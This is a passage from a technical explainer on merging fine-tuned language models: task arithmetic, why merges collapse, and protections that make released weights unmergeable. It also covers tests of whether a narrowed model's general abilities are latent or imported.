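A network of 10 million weights could hardly contain the ability to write programs or solve competition problems, so the specialised model must still have had most of it. The science score, however, ended up above the ancestor's, probably because the side networks learned from training questions for the same 15 benchmarks that later measured the recovery. Some of the improvement is therefore new learning or practice with the test formats, and the study has no general test outside those 15.

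Much of the repair is also the same for every model, apparently because training on different narrow tasks does rather similar damage. When the researchers gave all the Qwen models one shared side network and ignored their fingerprints, the average general score fell by only 2.2 points, out of a total gain of about 7.

The minute it takes to repair a new model does not include preparation. Each ancestor requires training nine specialised models, then a side network for each of them (1,500 steps apiece), and then the generating network (3,000 steps). The general training data contained about 71,000 examples with answers. This preparation is worthwhile for an organisation that repeatedly specialises the same ancestor, but not for someone with a single model to repair.

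The researchers tested HyperRepair only on adapters for two base models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They did not test fully fine-tuned models, chat models, refusals or tool use. The repair may also not have been necessary for adapters. Anyone who can take the fingerprint has the ancestor, and if the adapter is still separate, a gate that detects general prompts could turn it off. The model would then have all of the ancestor's general ability on those prompts instead of 93.4%. HyperRepair would be more useful when the specialisation can't be turned off, as with a folded adapter or full fine-tuning, or when a prompt needs both the specialised skill and a general one.

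## Why weight differences combine, and when they do not

Adding weights can add abilities, which is surprising because changes in different layers of a neural network affect each other. Each layer multiplies what it receives from the one before. For example, a network might have only two weights, both equal to 1, and multiply its input by the first and then the second. One round of training raises the first weight to 1.01. Another, starting from the same original network, raises the second weight to 1.01. For an input of 1, each trained network outputs 1.01, so the combined output would be 1.02 if the two effects simply added up. Adding both weight changes gives 1.01 × 1.01 = 1.0201, which is almost the same. With changes of 0.5 instead of 0.01, the effects would add up to 2, but the network would output 2.25. Fine-tuning usually changes weights by small amounts, which is partly why adding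 the changes works.

### A shared region of low error

Researchers often picture a model's error, or loss, as the height of a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights. Pretraining brings a model down into a wide, fairly flat basin, and fine-tuned copies often stay there. *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning* (Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars, 2025) gives the usual explanation that averaging these copies helps because the average lies nearer the middle of the basin, where the quirks of individual training runs cancel out.

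Two models are linearly connected if the loss L stays about the same all along the straight line between them:

L((1 − α)θ1 + αθ2) ≈ L(θ1) ≈ L(θ2), for every α from 0 to 1

Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, note that this usually happens because the models share much of their training.

The definition suits two models trained on the same task, but a medical model and its chat sibling have different tasks. The sibling probably has a much lower error in conversation, so the error changes along the line between them and the condition fails. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that a different kind of connection can still hold in such cases.

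### Cross-task linearity

Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called features, for the next layer to use. Let f_l(θ) stand for the features at layer l when a model with weights θ reads a particular input. Cross-task linearity means that blending the weights of two fine-tuned models blends their features in the same proportion, at every layer:

f_l((1 − α)θ1 + αθ2) ≈ (1 − α)f_l(θ1) + αf_l(θ2)

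As an invented example, suppose a layer has two features, one that responds to medical terms and one that responds to instructions. For a certain prompt, the ancestor's feature values are (2, 1), the medical model's are (5, 1) and the chat sibling's are (2, 4). An equal blend of the two descendants should have values of about (3.5, 2.5), which keeps half of each improvement.

The rule for addition follows from the rule for blending. The midpoint between the two descendants is also the midpoint between the ancestor and the model with both task vectors added. If the rule holds along both lines, the two expressions for the midpoint's features must agree, which gives

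f_l(θ0 + τ1 + τ2) ≈ f_l(θ1) + f_l(θ2) − f_l(θ0)

In the example, this gives (5, 1) + (2, 4) − (2, 1) = (5, 4), so the summed model keeps both improvements in full. But the rule now has to hold at the summed model's distance from the ancestor.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested the blending rule on small image models. They pretrained one network on handwritten digits and fine-tuned copies on digits rotated by different angles. They pretrained another on five classes of photographs and fine-tuned copies on other sets of five. For each test image, they compared the blended model's features with a blend of the two original models' features. The directions nearly matched, even though the original models' features clearly differed. The lengths were also close.

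They do not claim the rule holds for every network. Their attempt at a proof links it to how flat the loss landscape is and how close the two models are, which fits the two-weight example above.

Even perfect linearity doesn't guarantee a useful model, because the result also depends on how the two tasks are related. If medical training raised a feature by 3 and chat training lowered it by 3, adding the two changes would return the feature to the ancestor's value and lose both improvements.

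### Conditions for success

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves when task arithmetic works in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Every task is a yes/no question whose answer depends on whether more of the input's tokens carry a pattern μ or its opposite, −μ. Tokens that carry neither do not affect the answer.

The relation between two tasks is a single number, γ = μ1 · μ2, which runs from −1 to 1. (The paper calls it α.) Tasks are aligned if γ is positive, unrelated if it is zero and contradictory if it is negative. The model θ0 + τ1 + λτ2 does both tasks well if

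γ ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 1 − γ + β

where β is a small number that depends on the training. Two unrelated tasks need a λ of about 1. If γ is 0.8, a λ slightly above 0.2 is enough, because the first task vector already does most of the second task's work. The possible extra error on the first task grows with λβ, so a very large λ is risky. For contradictory tasks, no λ makes both errors small.

To see whether larger models behave similarly, Li and colleagues trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, all coloured red or green. In the first task, 95% of the odd digits were red and 95% of the even ones were green. In the second task, colour followed nearly the same rule, no rule or the opposite rule. The table gives the best λ they found and, in brackets, the change from a model fine-tuned for that task alone.

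| Second task | Measured correlation | Best λ | Accuracy, first task | Accuracy, second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0.2 | 95.6 (0.0) | 92.5 (−3.2) |
| Unrelated | 0.16 | 1.4 | 91.8 (−3.1) | 88.4 (−5.7) |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | 0.6 | 79.5 (−16.7) | 62.5 (−33.7) |

The contradictory pair fails because red indicates an odd number in one task and an even number in the other, and nothing in the picture shows which task the model is doing. This is less of a problem for language models, since a prompt can often make the task clear.

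Subtraction works under almost the opposite conditions to addition. With unrelated tasks, a λ of −0.6 reduced accuracy on the second task to 50.3%, no better than guessing, and left the first at 95.0%. With contradictory tasks, a λ of −1 cut accuracy on the second to 5.0%. With aligned tasks, no tested λ removed one skill while keeping the other. An unwanted habit may therefore be difficult to subtract from a chat vector if it is closely related to a wanted one.

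A third theorem covers new tasks that have no task vector. If γ_i is the new task's overlap with known task i, and the known tasks are unrelated, adding their vectors, each scaled by its λ_i, works when λ1γ1 + λ2γ2 + … and λ1γ1² + λ2γ2² + … both exceed 1 by some margin and no λ_i is too large. With one known task and an overlap of 0.5, the second sum exceeds 1 only if λ is above 4, which could easily be too large. In the digit experiment, adding 1.2 times one vector and subtracting 0.6 times another gave 91.7% on a new colour rule, close to the 92.2% from direct fine-tuning.

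These proofs explain why one λ can suit one pair of tasks and not another, but they don't give a value of λ for a real language model, whose tasks involve many patterns at once. The correlation between two tasks is still easy to estimate. Li and colleagues ran both fine-tuned models on the two test sets, subtracted each model's average output and measured the cosine similarity of what remained. A clearly negative similarity is a reason for caution before merging.

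### Experts with too much training

Horoi and colleagues tested whether better specialists make better merged models. They fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks and T5-Base on seven language tasks, for between 2 and 2,048 steps, and merged the specialists at each stage. The table shows average accuracy.

| Experts | Training steps | Experts alone | Merged, task arithmetic | Merged, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
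| Image models | 256 | 88.4 | 72.7 | 75.8 |
| Image models | 2,048 | 90.0 | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| Image models, adapters | 128 | | 67.0 | 66.9 |
| Image models, adapters | 2,048 | 87.6 | 61.1 | 50.7 |
| Language models | 256 | 78.2 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| Language models | 2,048 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 72.2 |

Longer training improved the image experts by 1.6 points on their own tasks but made the merged models two to three points worse. The loss was larger for adapters, especially at low rank. Extra training did not harm plain averaging of fully fine-tuned models, but that method reached only 65.9% on the image tasks. A later checkpoint that scores higher than an earlier one by itself but lower after merging is a sign of overtraining.

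The cause seems to be memorisation. Early in fine-tuning, Horoi and colleagues scored the difficulty of every training image by how far the model's predicted probabilities were from the right answer. The models learned the easy images almost at once. After the first 100 steps, the hardest tenth of the images accounted for over half of total error, so the later weight changes mostly fitted those images.

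They then trained 40 models for each image task, leaving out different images each time, and compared models that had seen a particular image with models that had not. For the hardest images, having seen the image raised the model's confidence in the right answer by 0.21 at step 256 and by 0.45 at step 2,048. For easy images, the difference never exceeded 0.01. Merging also destroyed this image-specific learning first. Over half of the images that the experts got right and the merged models got wrong were among the hardest 30%.

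However, removing the hardest images from the training data made merged models worse, so stopping training sooner is the better remedy. Horoi and colleagues stopped training each language expert once its accuracy on held-out examples no longer improved, which took 485 steps on average. Alone, these experts scored 82.3%, which was as good as experts trained for 2,048 steps. When merged by task arithmetic, they scored 75.0%, about five points more than the merged 2,048-step experts.

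Someone repairing a finished model can't shorten its training, but may be able to find an earlier checkpoint of the model or its sibling. The benefit of using one could be smaller than in these tests, because they merged seven or eight experts and a typical repair combines only two.

### Tasks that fail under every method

Sometimes one ability collapses regardless of the merging method. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several language models separately on eight short language tasks, then merged each model's eight fine-tuned versions using each of five methods. These are the percentages of correct answers on three of the tasks for Qwen2.5 7B.

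| Task | Expert alone | Average | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a review positive? | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 21.1 | 43.7 |

DARE's zero is a failure of the method, since the other methods handled that task well. In the second and third rows, the collapse appears to depend on the task. In a statistical test, the task had a very strong effect on how much accuracy the merge lost (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶), while the method had no detectable effect (p = 0.58). Adapters for Mistral 7B gave a similar result. In about two thirds of 25 random groups of eight, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score.

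The exact scores suggest that some of these losses do not reflect lost knowledge. Five methods are unlikely to score exactly 63.2% independently, but they all would if the merged models gave the same answer to every question about duplicates. The pronoun task has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score near 20% means the model mostly chose the opposite answer or wrote something the scoring program could not read. This could happen if two of the eight tasks used the same answer word for opposite things, which would make them contradictory in Li and colleagues' sense. Reading a few dozen outputs is the quickest way to check.

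### Measuring a clash between representations

TIES assumes that merges fail because task vectors push the same weights in opposite directions. Cao, Ran and colleagues checked this by merging all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5 3B experts. None of four measures of conflict between weights, including the share of weights with opposite signs, had a significant correlation with the loss from merging. A measure of the models' internal features did, for every method except DARE. It works as follows:

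1. Take five examples from each task and run all of them through every expert.
2. Record the features at the last layer, and calculate the average distance d between each pair of experts.
3. Rescale the distances so that the closest pair has a similarity of 1 and the most distant pair 0:

similarity = (d_max − d) / (d_max − d_min)

4. For each task, average its similarities with all the others and take the reciprocal. The result is the task's merging difficulty.

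The pronoun expert's similarities with the other seven were 0.245, 0.317, 0, 0.446, 0.206, 0.037 and 0.181. They average 0.205, so its difficulty is 1/0.205, or about 4.9. The next highest difficulty was 2.5, for the duplicate questions. Because of the rescaling, a score is meaningful only within its group, and the formula can't be used with only two models.

The measure has some practical value. In one group of adapters, a task with a difficulty of 5.05 lost 71% of its score under TIES. After Cao, Ran and colleagues replaced it with easier tasks, the worst loss in the group was under 20%. The paper reports no exceptions, but the measure missed failures in a second group, where two tasks with low difficulties of 1.62 and 1.94 lost between 30% and 58% of their scores, depending on the method. Each group has only eight tasks, so one extreme case can produce much of a correlation.

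The result also seems to conflict with Horoi and colleagues' finding that disagreement between weights increases during overtraining, but both could be right. Disagreement may grow as training goes on without explaining why some pairs of tasks merge better than others. Twenty-eight pairs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### What the mathematical bound means

Cao, Ran and colleagues also proved a limit on how closely a merged model can match its sources. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two experts' features at some layer, as a root mean square over the inputs. If two experts are Δ apart, no third model can be closer than Δ/2 to both, just as no town can be within 40 kilometres of two cities that are 100 kilometres apart. The mean squared distance from at least one expert must therefore be

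at least Δ²/4

The theorem's minimum is Δ²/4, which is 9 if Δ is 6. The paper also argues that some weighted average stays within Δ² × d/(2(d + 1)), where d is now the number of features in the layer. For a large layer this is close to Δ²/2, or 18 in the example. The paper's introduction presents this larger number as the minimum, which does not match the theorem.

The upper limit requires the features to blend in the same way as the weights. The paper derives this condition from a low-loss path between the models, but Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that models can have one property without the other.

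The lower limit needs no such assumption and applies to any model, including one trained on all eight tasks in the ordinary way. Such a model can be good at several tasks without sharing the features of any separate expert. It also needs to resemble the pronoun expert only on pronoun questions, whereas the limit compares all the models on the same inputs. The theorem therefore restricts how well one model can match the internal features of several others. It doesn't prove that their abilities are incompatible, so a collapsed merge may still be a good starting point for a little training.

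### Shared knowledge lasts longer

Blending also affects knowledge that both models have differently from knowledge that only one has. To separate the two, Hess and colleagues trained an image model on 100 kinds of object, then trained copies of it on the same pictures with a small patch in one corner that gave away the answer half of the time. The patch was a colour for some copies and a pattern of black and white dots for others. Each copy learned its cue, reaching over 98.5% accuracy when the patch was present.

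In blends of a colour model and a dot model, each cue quickly stopped working as the share of the model that had learned it fell. When both models had learned the colour cue, it worked well at every blending ratio. Accuracy on pictures without patches, an ability both models had inherited from their ancestor, also held steady at around 61%. It rose to 62.7% when one model's training had started from the other model instead of from the ancestor. In general, blending successive versions of one model preserved more than blending two models trained in parallel.

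The experiment used a small network and artificial cues, so the fading may happen at a different speed in language models. But the pattern fits the trade-off in Goedel-Prover, where no blend with the ancestor was good at both proofs and tool calls. It also suggests that blending works best for abilities that the specialised model still partly has. If a skill drops steeply as one model's share of the blend falls, that model is probably the only one with the skill, and adding a full task vector is a better choice than averaging.

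### When the search for coefficients does harm

People usually choose λ by testing several values and keeping the one that scores best. Yang, Huang and colleagues show that this can damage abilities that the search doesn't test. They merged four versions of Qwen3-1.7B, each specialised in one task: answering bank customers' questions, medical diagnosis, following instructions or judging how useful an answer is. They tried ten values of a shared λ, scored each on these four tasks, and then tested school mathematics and programming, which had not been part of the search.

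| Qwen3-1.7B | Four target tasks | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 73.6 | 61.3 | 21.7 |
| DARE | 72.3 | 72.7 | 44.3 |
| TIES | 57.9 | 55.0 | 51.3 |
| Task arithmetic, then brief training | 76.9 | 77.0 | 50.0 |

The pretrained model scored 50.7% on programming, though with a different prompt format. The model from task arithmetic scored less than half of that, and the problem did not show in its scores on the target tasks. A search that measures only the target tasks cannot detect losses in other abilities, and narrow fine-tuning has the same limitation.

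The last row comes from training an adapter on a small set of examples from the target tasks, starting from a merge with a fixed λ. This avoided the damage to programming on the 1.7B model, but on Qwen3-0.6B the same kind of training lowered the average programming score from 30.7% to 25.7%. It is safer to include control tasks in the search and reject any λ that lowers their scores too far.

### Merging whatever is available

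Public model libraries contain thousands of descendants of the popular base models, and merging a few might bring a general improvement. Hitit and colleagues merged random groups of these descendants. Only a quarter of the individual descendants beat their base on the average of 16 tests. With task arithmetic, about half of the merges of two models beat the base, as did 88% of the merges of four and every merge of six or more, but the gains were small.

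Larger merges also beat the best single descendant for three of the four base models. They never did for Llama 3.1 8B, because one of its descendants was unusually good.

Distance from the base was a useful warning sign. Most methods kept the merged weights within about 50 of the base. Two methods that reshape the main directions of the task vectors moved the weights by 100 to more than 300, and when they merged all twelve models, average accuracy fell by 2.4 and 5.4 points. Models with clear and separate roles were much easier to merge. A merge of mathematics and medical models did nearly as well in each field as merges from that field alone. Choosing a sibling for the one missing ability is therefore more promising than merging an assortment of descendants.

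### Diagnosing a bad merge

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every test collapses, or the output is gibberish | The wrong ancestor, as probably happened in some ReasonAny merges, or too large a change | Check the ancestor, then lower λ |
| One task fails under several methods while others survive | Clashing features or answer formats | Read the outputs, then train briefly from the merge or keep separate adapters |
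| One skill rises only as the other falls, at every λ | Contradictory tasks | Compare the two models' outputs on the same inputs, and make the task explicit in the prompt |
| A later checkpoint is better alone but worse after merging | Overtraining | Use an earlier checkpoint |
| A skill fades quickly as its model's share falls | Only one of the models has the skill | Add the full task vector instead of averaging |
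| Target scores are good but control scores fall | A search that measured only the targets | Search again with the control tasks included |
| Nothing changes much | Siblings without the missing ability | Test the sibling alone, and choose one that has the ability |

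## Protecting a released model against merging

The same arithmetic that adds a missing ability to a specialised model can also copy that model's specialised skill into another model. If a company publishes the weights of a medical model, a competitor can merge them into its own product within minutes, even if the licence forbids it. Watermarks and similar marks can help the owner prove this afterwards, but they don't prevent it. Since 2025, several groups have tried to make published models unmergeable.

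Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, set two conditions for protecting a model against merging. The protected model must work well alone, and merging it must give a much worse result than merging an unprotected model that is equally good alone. The comparison is necessary because ordinary merges also lose some accuracy.

### Rewriting the weights

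*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) introduced PaRaMS, the first protection of this kind. Unrelated models are hard to combine partly because their neurons are in different orders, and PaRaMS deliberately creates this mismatch.

A network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to show the effect. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight. The network then multiplies each neuron's value by an outgoing weight and adds the results.

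| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for an input of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 1 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 10 |
| Neurons swapped | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | 5 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 10 |
| Average of the two | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18 |

The first two networks behave identically, but their average gives 18 instead of 10. Averaging the original with an unswapped copy would have given 10.

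For a full layer, let P be a matrix that reorders the neurons, and σ the function that each neuron applies to its input. The rewritten weights and biases are

W1′ = PW1, b1′ = Pb1, W2′ = W2Pᵀ

and the output stays the same because Pᵀ reverses the reordering:

W2Pᵀσ(PW1x + Pb1) = W2σ(W1x + b1)

Wei and colleagues choose the order that puts the weights as far as possible from the ancestor's. They also rescale parts of the attention layers.

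Merge-Lock, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Model Unmerging*, makes larger changes to the attention layers. These layers compare tokens by multiplying numbers called queries by numbers called keys, and only the product matters. A query of 3 and a key of 4 give 12, as do a query of 6 and a key of 2, but the averages of the two pairs, 4.5 and 3, give 13.5. Merge-Lock does the same with whole matrices, using a random matrix A and its inverse:

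(QA)(A⁻¹Kᵀ) = QKᵀ

A second pair of matrices disguises the rest of the layer. The owner can keep these matrices as a secret key and share them with authorised users, who can then restore the original weights.

In one image model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the query and key weights an average distance of 0.3 from the ancestor's. PaRaMS increased that distance to 20.1, and Merge-Lock increased it to 270.3. These larger distances could make a protected model appear unrelated to its ancestor in the second section's quick ancestry test, which relies on a small difference in weights.

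Merge-Lock's cancellation works only if the model multiplies the queries and keys without changing them first. Llama and many other current language models first rotate both according to each token's position, so a general matrix A would change the model's output. Wang and colleagues' language tests used Flan-T5, an older model without this rotation. *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging* presents MergeBarrier, which is designed specifically for open language models and is meant to break the low-error path between a model and related models.

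### Training an update that works only at full strength

Protecting a model by rewriting its weights requires access to all of them, so the approach is poorly suited to adapters. Someone who publishes only an adapter can't reorder the neurons of the ancestor that other people will attach it to. When Jang and colleagues adapted Merge-Lock to image-model adapters, accuracy fell from 88.1% to about 5% even without merging. Adapters protected with PaRaMS still worked alone, but the protection didn't stop them from merging as well as unprotected ones.

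Their own method, TRAP2, builds the protection in during training. Let L(c) be the error on the specialised task when the specialised task vector has strength c, so that the weights are θ0 + cτ. Training minimises

J = L(1) − λ × (average of w(c)L(c) over other values of c)

The first term trains the model to be accurate at full strength. The second term is subtracted, so training rewards high error at all other strengths. Here λ sets how much the second term counts and is not the coefficient of a task vector. Each training step draws one random value of c, excluding a narrow band around 1, and measures both errors on the same examples. The weighting w(c) = 1/c strengthens the training signal at low strengths, where it would otherwise be weak. A step takes 1.72 times as long as in ordinary adapter training.

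Averaging triggers the damage because it weakens every update. The average of N models is

θ0 + (τ1 + τ2 + … + τN)/N

so each task vector has a strength of 1/N. With just two models, c is already 0.5.

Jang and colleagues also prove a minimum for the damage from weakening alone. If the curvature of L between c and 1 is at least μ, and its slope at 1 is no steeper than ε, then

L(c) − L(1) ≥ (μ/2)(1 − c)² − ε(1 − c)

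Suppose ε is 0.1 and c is 0.5. If μ is 40, the error rises by at least 5 − 0.05 = 4.95. If μ is 0.4, the guaranteed rise is 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. TRAP2 in effect trains for a large μ. But the steep rise can't continue all the way down to c = 0, because the model there is the unmodified ancestor.

TRAP2 therefore also interferes with blending, the simplest repair for forgetting. When Jang and colleagues halved the strength of single protected adapters, accuracy collapsed on all eight image tasks, while the accuracy of unprotected adapters stayed fairly stable.

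*Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) introduces MergeGuard, which fine-tunes the model and then edits its weights. The fine-tuning penalises large weights, which is meant to spread the skill over many small ones. The edit leaves the most critical layers alone and subtracts the task vector from selected weights in the others. At the strength Chen and colleagues used, this returns the selected weights to the ancestor's values. Unlike a rewrite, MergeGuard changes the model's behaviour, so it probably reduces accuracy somewhat.

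### Accuracy alone and after merging

The table shows average accuracy in percent. The image models are versions of CLIP, and all the merges use task arithmetic except the one for Gemma 2, where Chen and colleagues tried several methods. The figures for PaRaMS and Merge-Lock on image pairs come from Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Protection | Test | Alone, before and after protection | Merged, unprotected | Merged, protected |
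|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaRaMS | Pairs of image classifiers | unchanged | 85.1 | 10.2 |
| Merge-Lock | Pairs of image classifiers | unchanged | 85.1 | 5.7 |
| PaRaMS | Llama 2, classifying emotions | 99.8, 99.8 | 97.6 | 21.4 |
| PaRaMS | Llama 2, classifying Twitter posts | 99.7, 99.7 | 95.3 | 35.8 |
| Merge-Lock | Flan-T5, pairs from eight language tasks | unchanged | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| TRAP2 | Eight image adapters at once | 88.1, 88.1 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
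| MergeGuard | Image classifiers | 94.1, 92.4 | 84.5 | 40.3 |
| MergeGuard | Gemma 2, school mathematics | | 69.6 | 1.5 |

Merging a protected model with another model usually ruins the skills of both. When Wei and colleagues merged a protected car classifier with an ordinary classifier of satellite and aerial images, accuracy fell from 70.3% to 0.5% on cars and from 94.2% to 2.1% on the aerial images. Several of the Flan-T5 tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of zero therefore suggests that the merged models no longer produced readable answers.

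The TRAP2 row is less impressive than it looks, because merging eight unprotected adapters gave only 48.3%, not far above the ancestor's 42.5%, so there was little skill to protect. Still, Jang and colleagues tried 13 combinations of merging method and setting on this model, searching for the best coefficient each time, and every protected merge scored below the ancestor. They also tested TRAP2 on Llama 3.1 8B with adapters for two sets of mathematics problems. Each protected adapter did about as well alone as an unprotected one, but accuracy collapsed over a wide range of blends. At the midpoint, one merged model answered a question about selling eggs with a long row of hash signs.

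MergeGuard's abstract gives the accuracy loss from the protection as under 1.5%, but the average loss on the image tasks was 1.8 points, and the loss on cars was 4.1 points. The protection was also weaker against plain weight averaging than against task arithmetic. Under averaging, accuracy on cars fell only from 81.6% to 76.6%. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, merged accuracy dropped sharply on instruction following, mathematics and programming.

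Studies of the same protection can report very different results. Wei and colleagues found that merges with a PaRaMS-protected model scored about 6–7% on a large CLIP model, while Chen and colleagues, who were comparing PaRaMS with MergeGuard, found an average of 63.4% on a model of the same size. The choice of tasks and coefficients may explain some of this gap, but owners would be wise to test a protection on their own model before relying on it.

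Some protections have also failed against deliberate attempts to remove them. In *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) largely undid several methods that protect a model by rewriting its weights, including Merge-Lock, and regained up to 97% of the performance of an unprotected merge.

### Protection does not make a model narrower

These methods protect a specialised skill from being absorbed into other models. This is a separate question from whether merging can help a specialised model regain its ancestor's general abilities.

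PaRaMS and Merge-Lock can't narrow a model's abilities, because they rewrite its weights without changing its output for any input. If the model could still do mathematics when forced to reason first, as OpenThinker could, it can still do so after the rewrite. The protection has an effect only when somebody combines the weights with other weights.

People who have the ancestor can still use it under any of these protections. They can keep both models and send general requests to the ancestor or, with a TRAP2 adapter, just turn the adapter off. The protection may prevent them from making a single set of weights with both the specialised skill and the general abilities.

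Resistance to averaging also doesn't show that a model would resist a short retraining. Wei and colleagues assume that the person merging lacks the resources to retrain, and Chen and colleagues rule out retraining and distillation (training one model to imitate another) for the same reason. This may be reasonable for someone trying to copy a skill with few resources, but it excludes one of the most effective repairs. Retraining on about a hundred examples restored most of Goedel-Prover's function calling.

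When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned merged models on a small amount of data from the tasks, unprotected merges reached 56.9% and TRAP2 merges only 45.5%, three points above the ancestor. This shows that a merge ruined by TRAP2 is hard to repair. We can infer much less from it about training the protected model by itself, because that training starts from weights that work.

None of the experiments by Wei, Wang, Jang, Chen and their colleagues tests whether a protected model can regain general abilities it lost in specialisation. Wei and colleagues came close when they merged their Llama 2 classifiers with a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, but they scored the result only on classification. Chen and colleagues' language tests include instruction following, but they measure only whether merging destroys a skill.

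Judging by these results, blending a protected model with its ancestor would probably fail under PaRaMS, Merge-Lock or TRAP2, because the blended model would produce gibberish instead of following instructions. Adding a chat vector to a rewritten model might do less damage, since the specialised weights stay at full strength, but the vector's changes would reach the wrong neurons and probably bring little conversational ability. TRAP2 keeps the neurons in their usual order, so the effect of adding a chat vector is harder to predict.

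If these guesses are right, protection also creates problems for legitimate users. A hospital that fine-tunes a protected model and finds that it refuses fewer harmful requests could not rely on interpolation or a safety vector to repair it, unless the owner supplied an unprotected copy or, with Merge-Lock, the key. Jang and colleagues recommend labelling protected releases as meant to be used alone. Without such a label, a user whose merge produces gibberish could easily think they had chosen the wrong ancestor or a bad coefficient.

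## Judging whether a narrowed model is separate from its general ancestor

Making a specialised model follow instructions again by adding a chat vector shows that the model can receive the ability, but not that it had kept it. Huang and colleagues' Traditional Chinese model, for example, had no previous chat training, yet Meta's chat vector still made it follow instructions.

A restored ability is imported if the repair supplies it, and latent if the specialised model still had it but didn't use it. Importing an ability requires a second source, such as the weights of the ancestor or a sibling. Anyone who finds the right prompt or a little training data can bring out a latent ability. Compared with an imported ability, a latent one is therefore much stronger evidence that specialisation never made the model narrow.

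Blends are the hardest case to classify. In the first section, interpolation counted as better evidence than a chat vector because it uses no third model, but the ancestor's weights still come from outside the specialised model. At α = 0 the blend is the ancestor, so recovery is complete but provides no evidence about the specialised model. A blend at α = 0.9 that restores most of a lost ability is much better evidence, since nine tenths of the specialisation is still in place. Reports of a blend's recovery score should include α.

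Recovery with no outside source is the clearest evidence that an ability was latent in the narrowed model. Most of OpenThinker's missing mathematical ability was certainly latent, since it came back when Feng and colleagues merely stopped the model from skipping its reasoning. Recovery after retraining on a few examples is the next best evidence, provided the examples have little to do with the abilities that return.

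### Control tests

Three inexpensive controls would make most restoration results easier to interpret.

One test is to add the same vector to a related model that never had the ability. Suppose a chat vector raises a medical model's score for following instructions from 5% to 80%. The experimenter gives the same medical training to a relative that had no chat training, then adds the same vector. If the relative's score rises from 5% to 75%, the vector alone explains nearly all of the gain. If it reaches only 20%, most of the gain depended on something the medical model had kept. A suitable relative is often easy to make because many developers release a pretrained model alongside its instruction-trained version. The experimenter should choose the vector's strength, λ, separately for each model, since a value that suits one may damage the other.

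Ilharco and colleagues subtracted random vectors to check that a task vector's direction mattered. The same check works for addition, using a random vector of the same size as the task vector. A random vector contains no ability, so if adding one brings an ability back, the ability must have been latent and only weakly suppressed. More likely, nothing will return. That would show that the task vector's direction matters, but not whether the vector supplies the ability or removes whatever was suppressing it.

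The control for a blend should add the random vector to the ancestor. The blend lies α times the length of τS from the ancestor, so the random vector should have that length too. If the resulting model also has the ability, the blend's success may show only that the ancestor can be moved that far without losing it. Training tends to change each weight matrix in a few strong directions, while plain noise spreads over all directions, so a fairer random vector would keep the strengths of the real change in each matrix and randomise only its directions.

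**The cost of learning the ability from nothing.** This control trains the specialised model and the relative on the same data until both reach a target score, then compares how much training each one needed:

savings = 1 − (training the specialised model needs) / (training the relative needs)

If the specialised model needs 100 examples and the relative needs 5,000, the savings are 0.98. If the relative needs only 125, the savings are 0.2, and the ability was simply easy to learn. Counting tokens processed is better than counting examples, because a small set of examples can be repeated many times. Relearning speed has also been informative for image models. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) found that small adapters brought back removed content quickly after some removal methods and slowly after others.

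### Goedel-Prover under the same scrutiny

Goedel-Prover's tool calling is the best candidate for a latent ability, but Qwen3-32B, the prover's ancestor, wrote the searches in its 100 retraining examples. The training therefore imported some of the ancestor's behaviour as text instead of as weights. This could explain why the prover learned to search a mathematics library, but it hardly explains why it could call databases and file systems again.

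Another result from Chung and colleagues may support the same conclusion. After the prover's first round of specialisation, its developers trained it with reinforcement learning on Lean problems alone. Before either version had seen the 100 examples, the later one scored 18.1% on function calling and the earlier one 4.6%. Since this training involved no tools, the improvement suggests that the ability was latent. However, at about this stage the developers also averaged the model with its base model, which could have brought in some tool-calling ability from the base model. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

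Chung and colleagues' results on restraint give another reason not to infer much from recovery levelling off at about 100 examples. The model correctly made no call in 21.7% of cases after training on 100 examples, 36.3% after 1,000, 49.2% after 18,000 and 67.1% after 120,000. None of the examples taught restraint, even though a steady rise like this is supposed to mean that a model is learning from scratch. The more likely cause is that training repeated the smaller sets more often, which strengthened the habit of calling a tool. A related model trained in exactly the same way would be a much better guide than the shape of a recovery curve.

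### Drexler's case for bounded services

Whether a model's latent abilities matter depends on what was supposed to keep it narrow. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest argument for building advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of as one general agent. Some of these services could develop new ones, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could.

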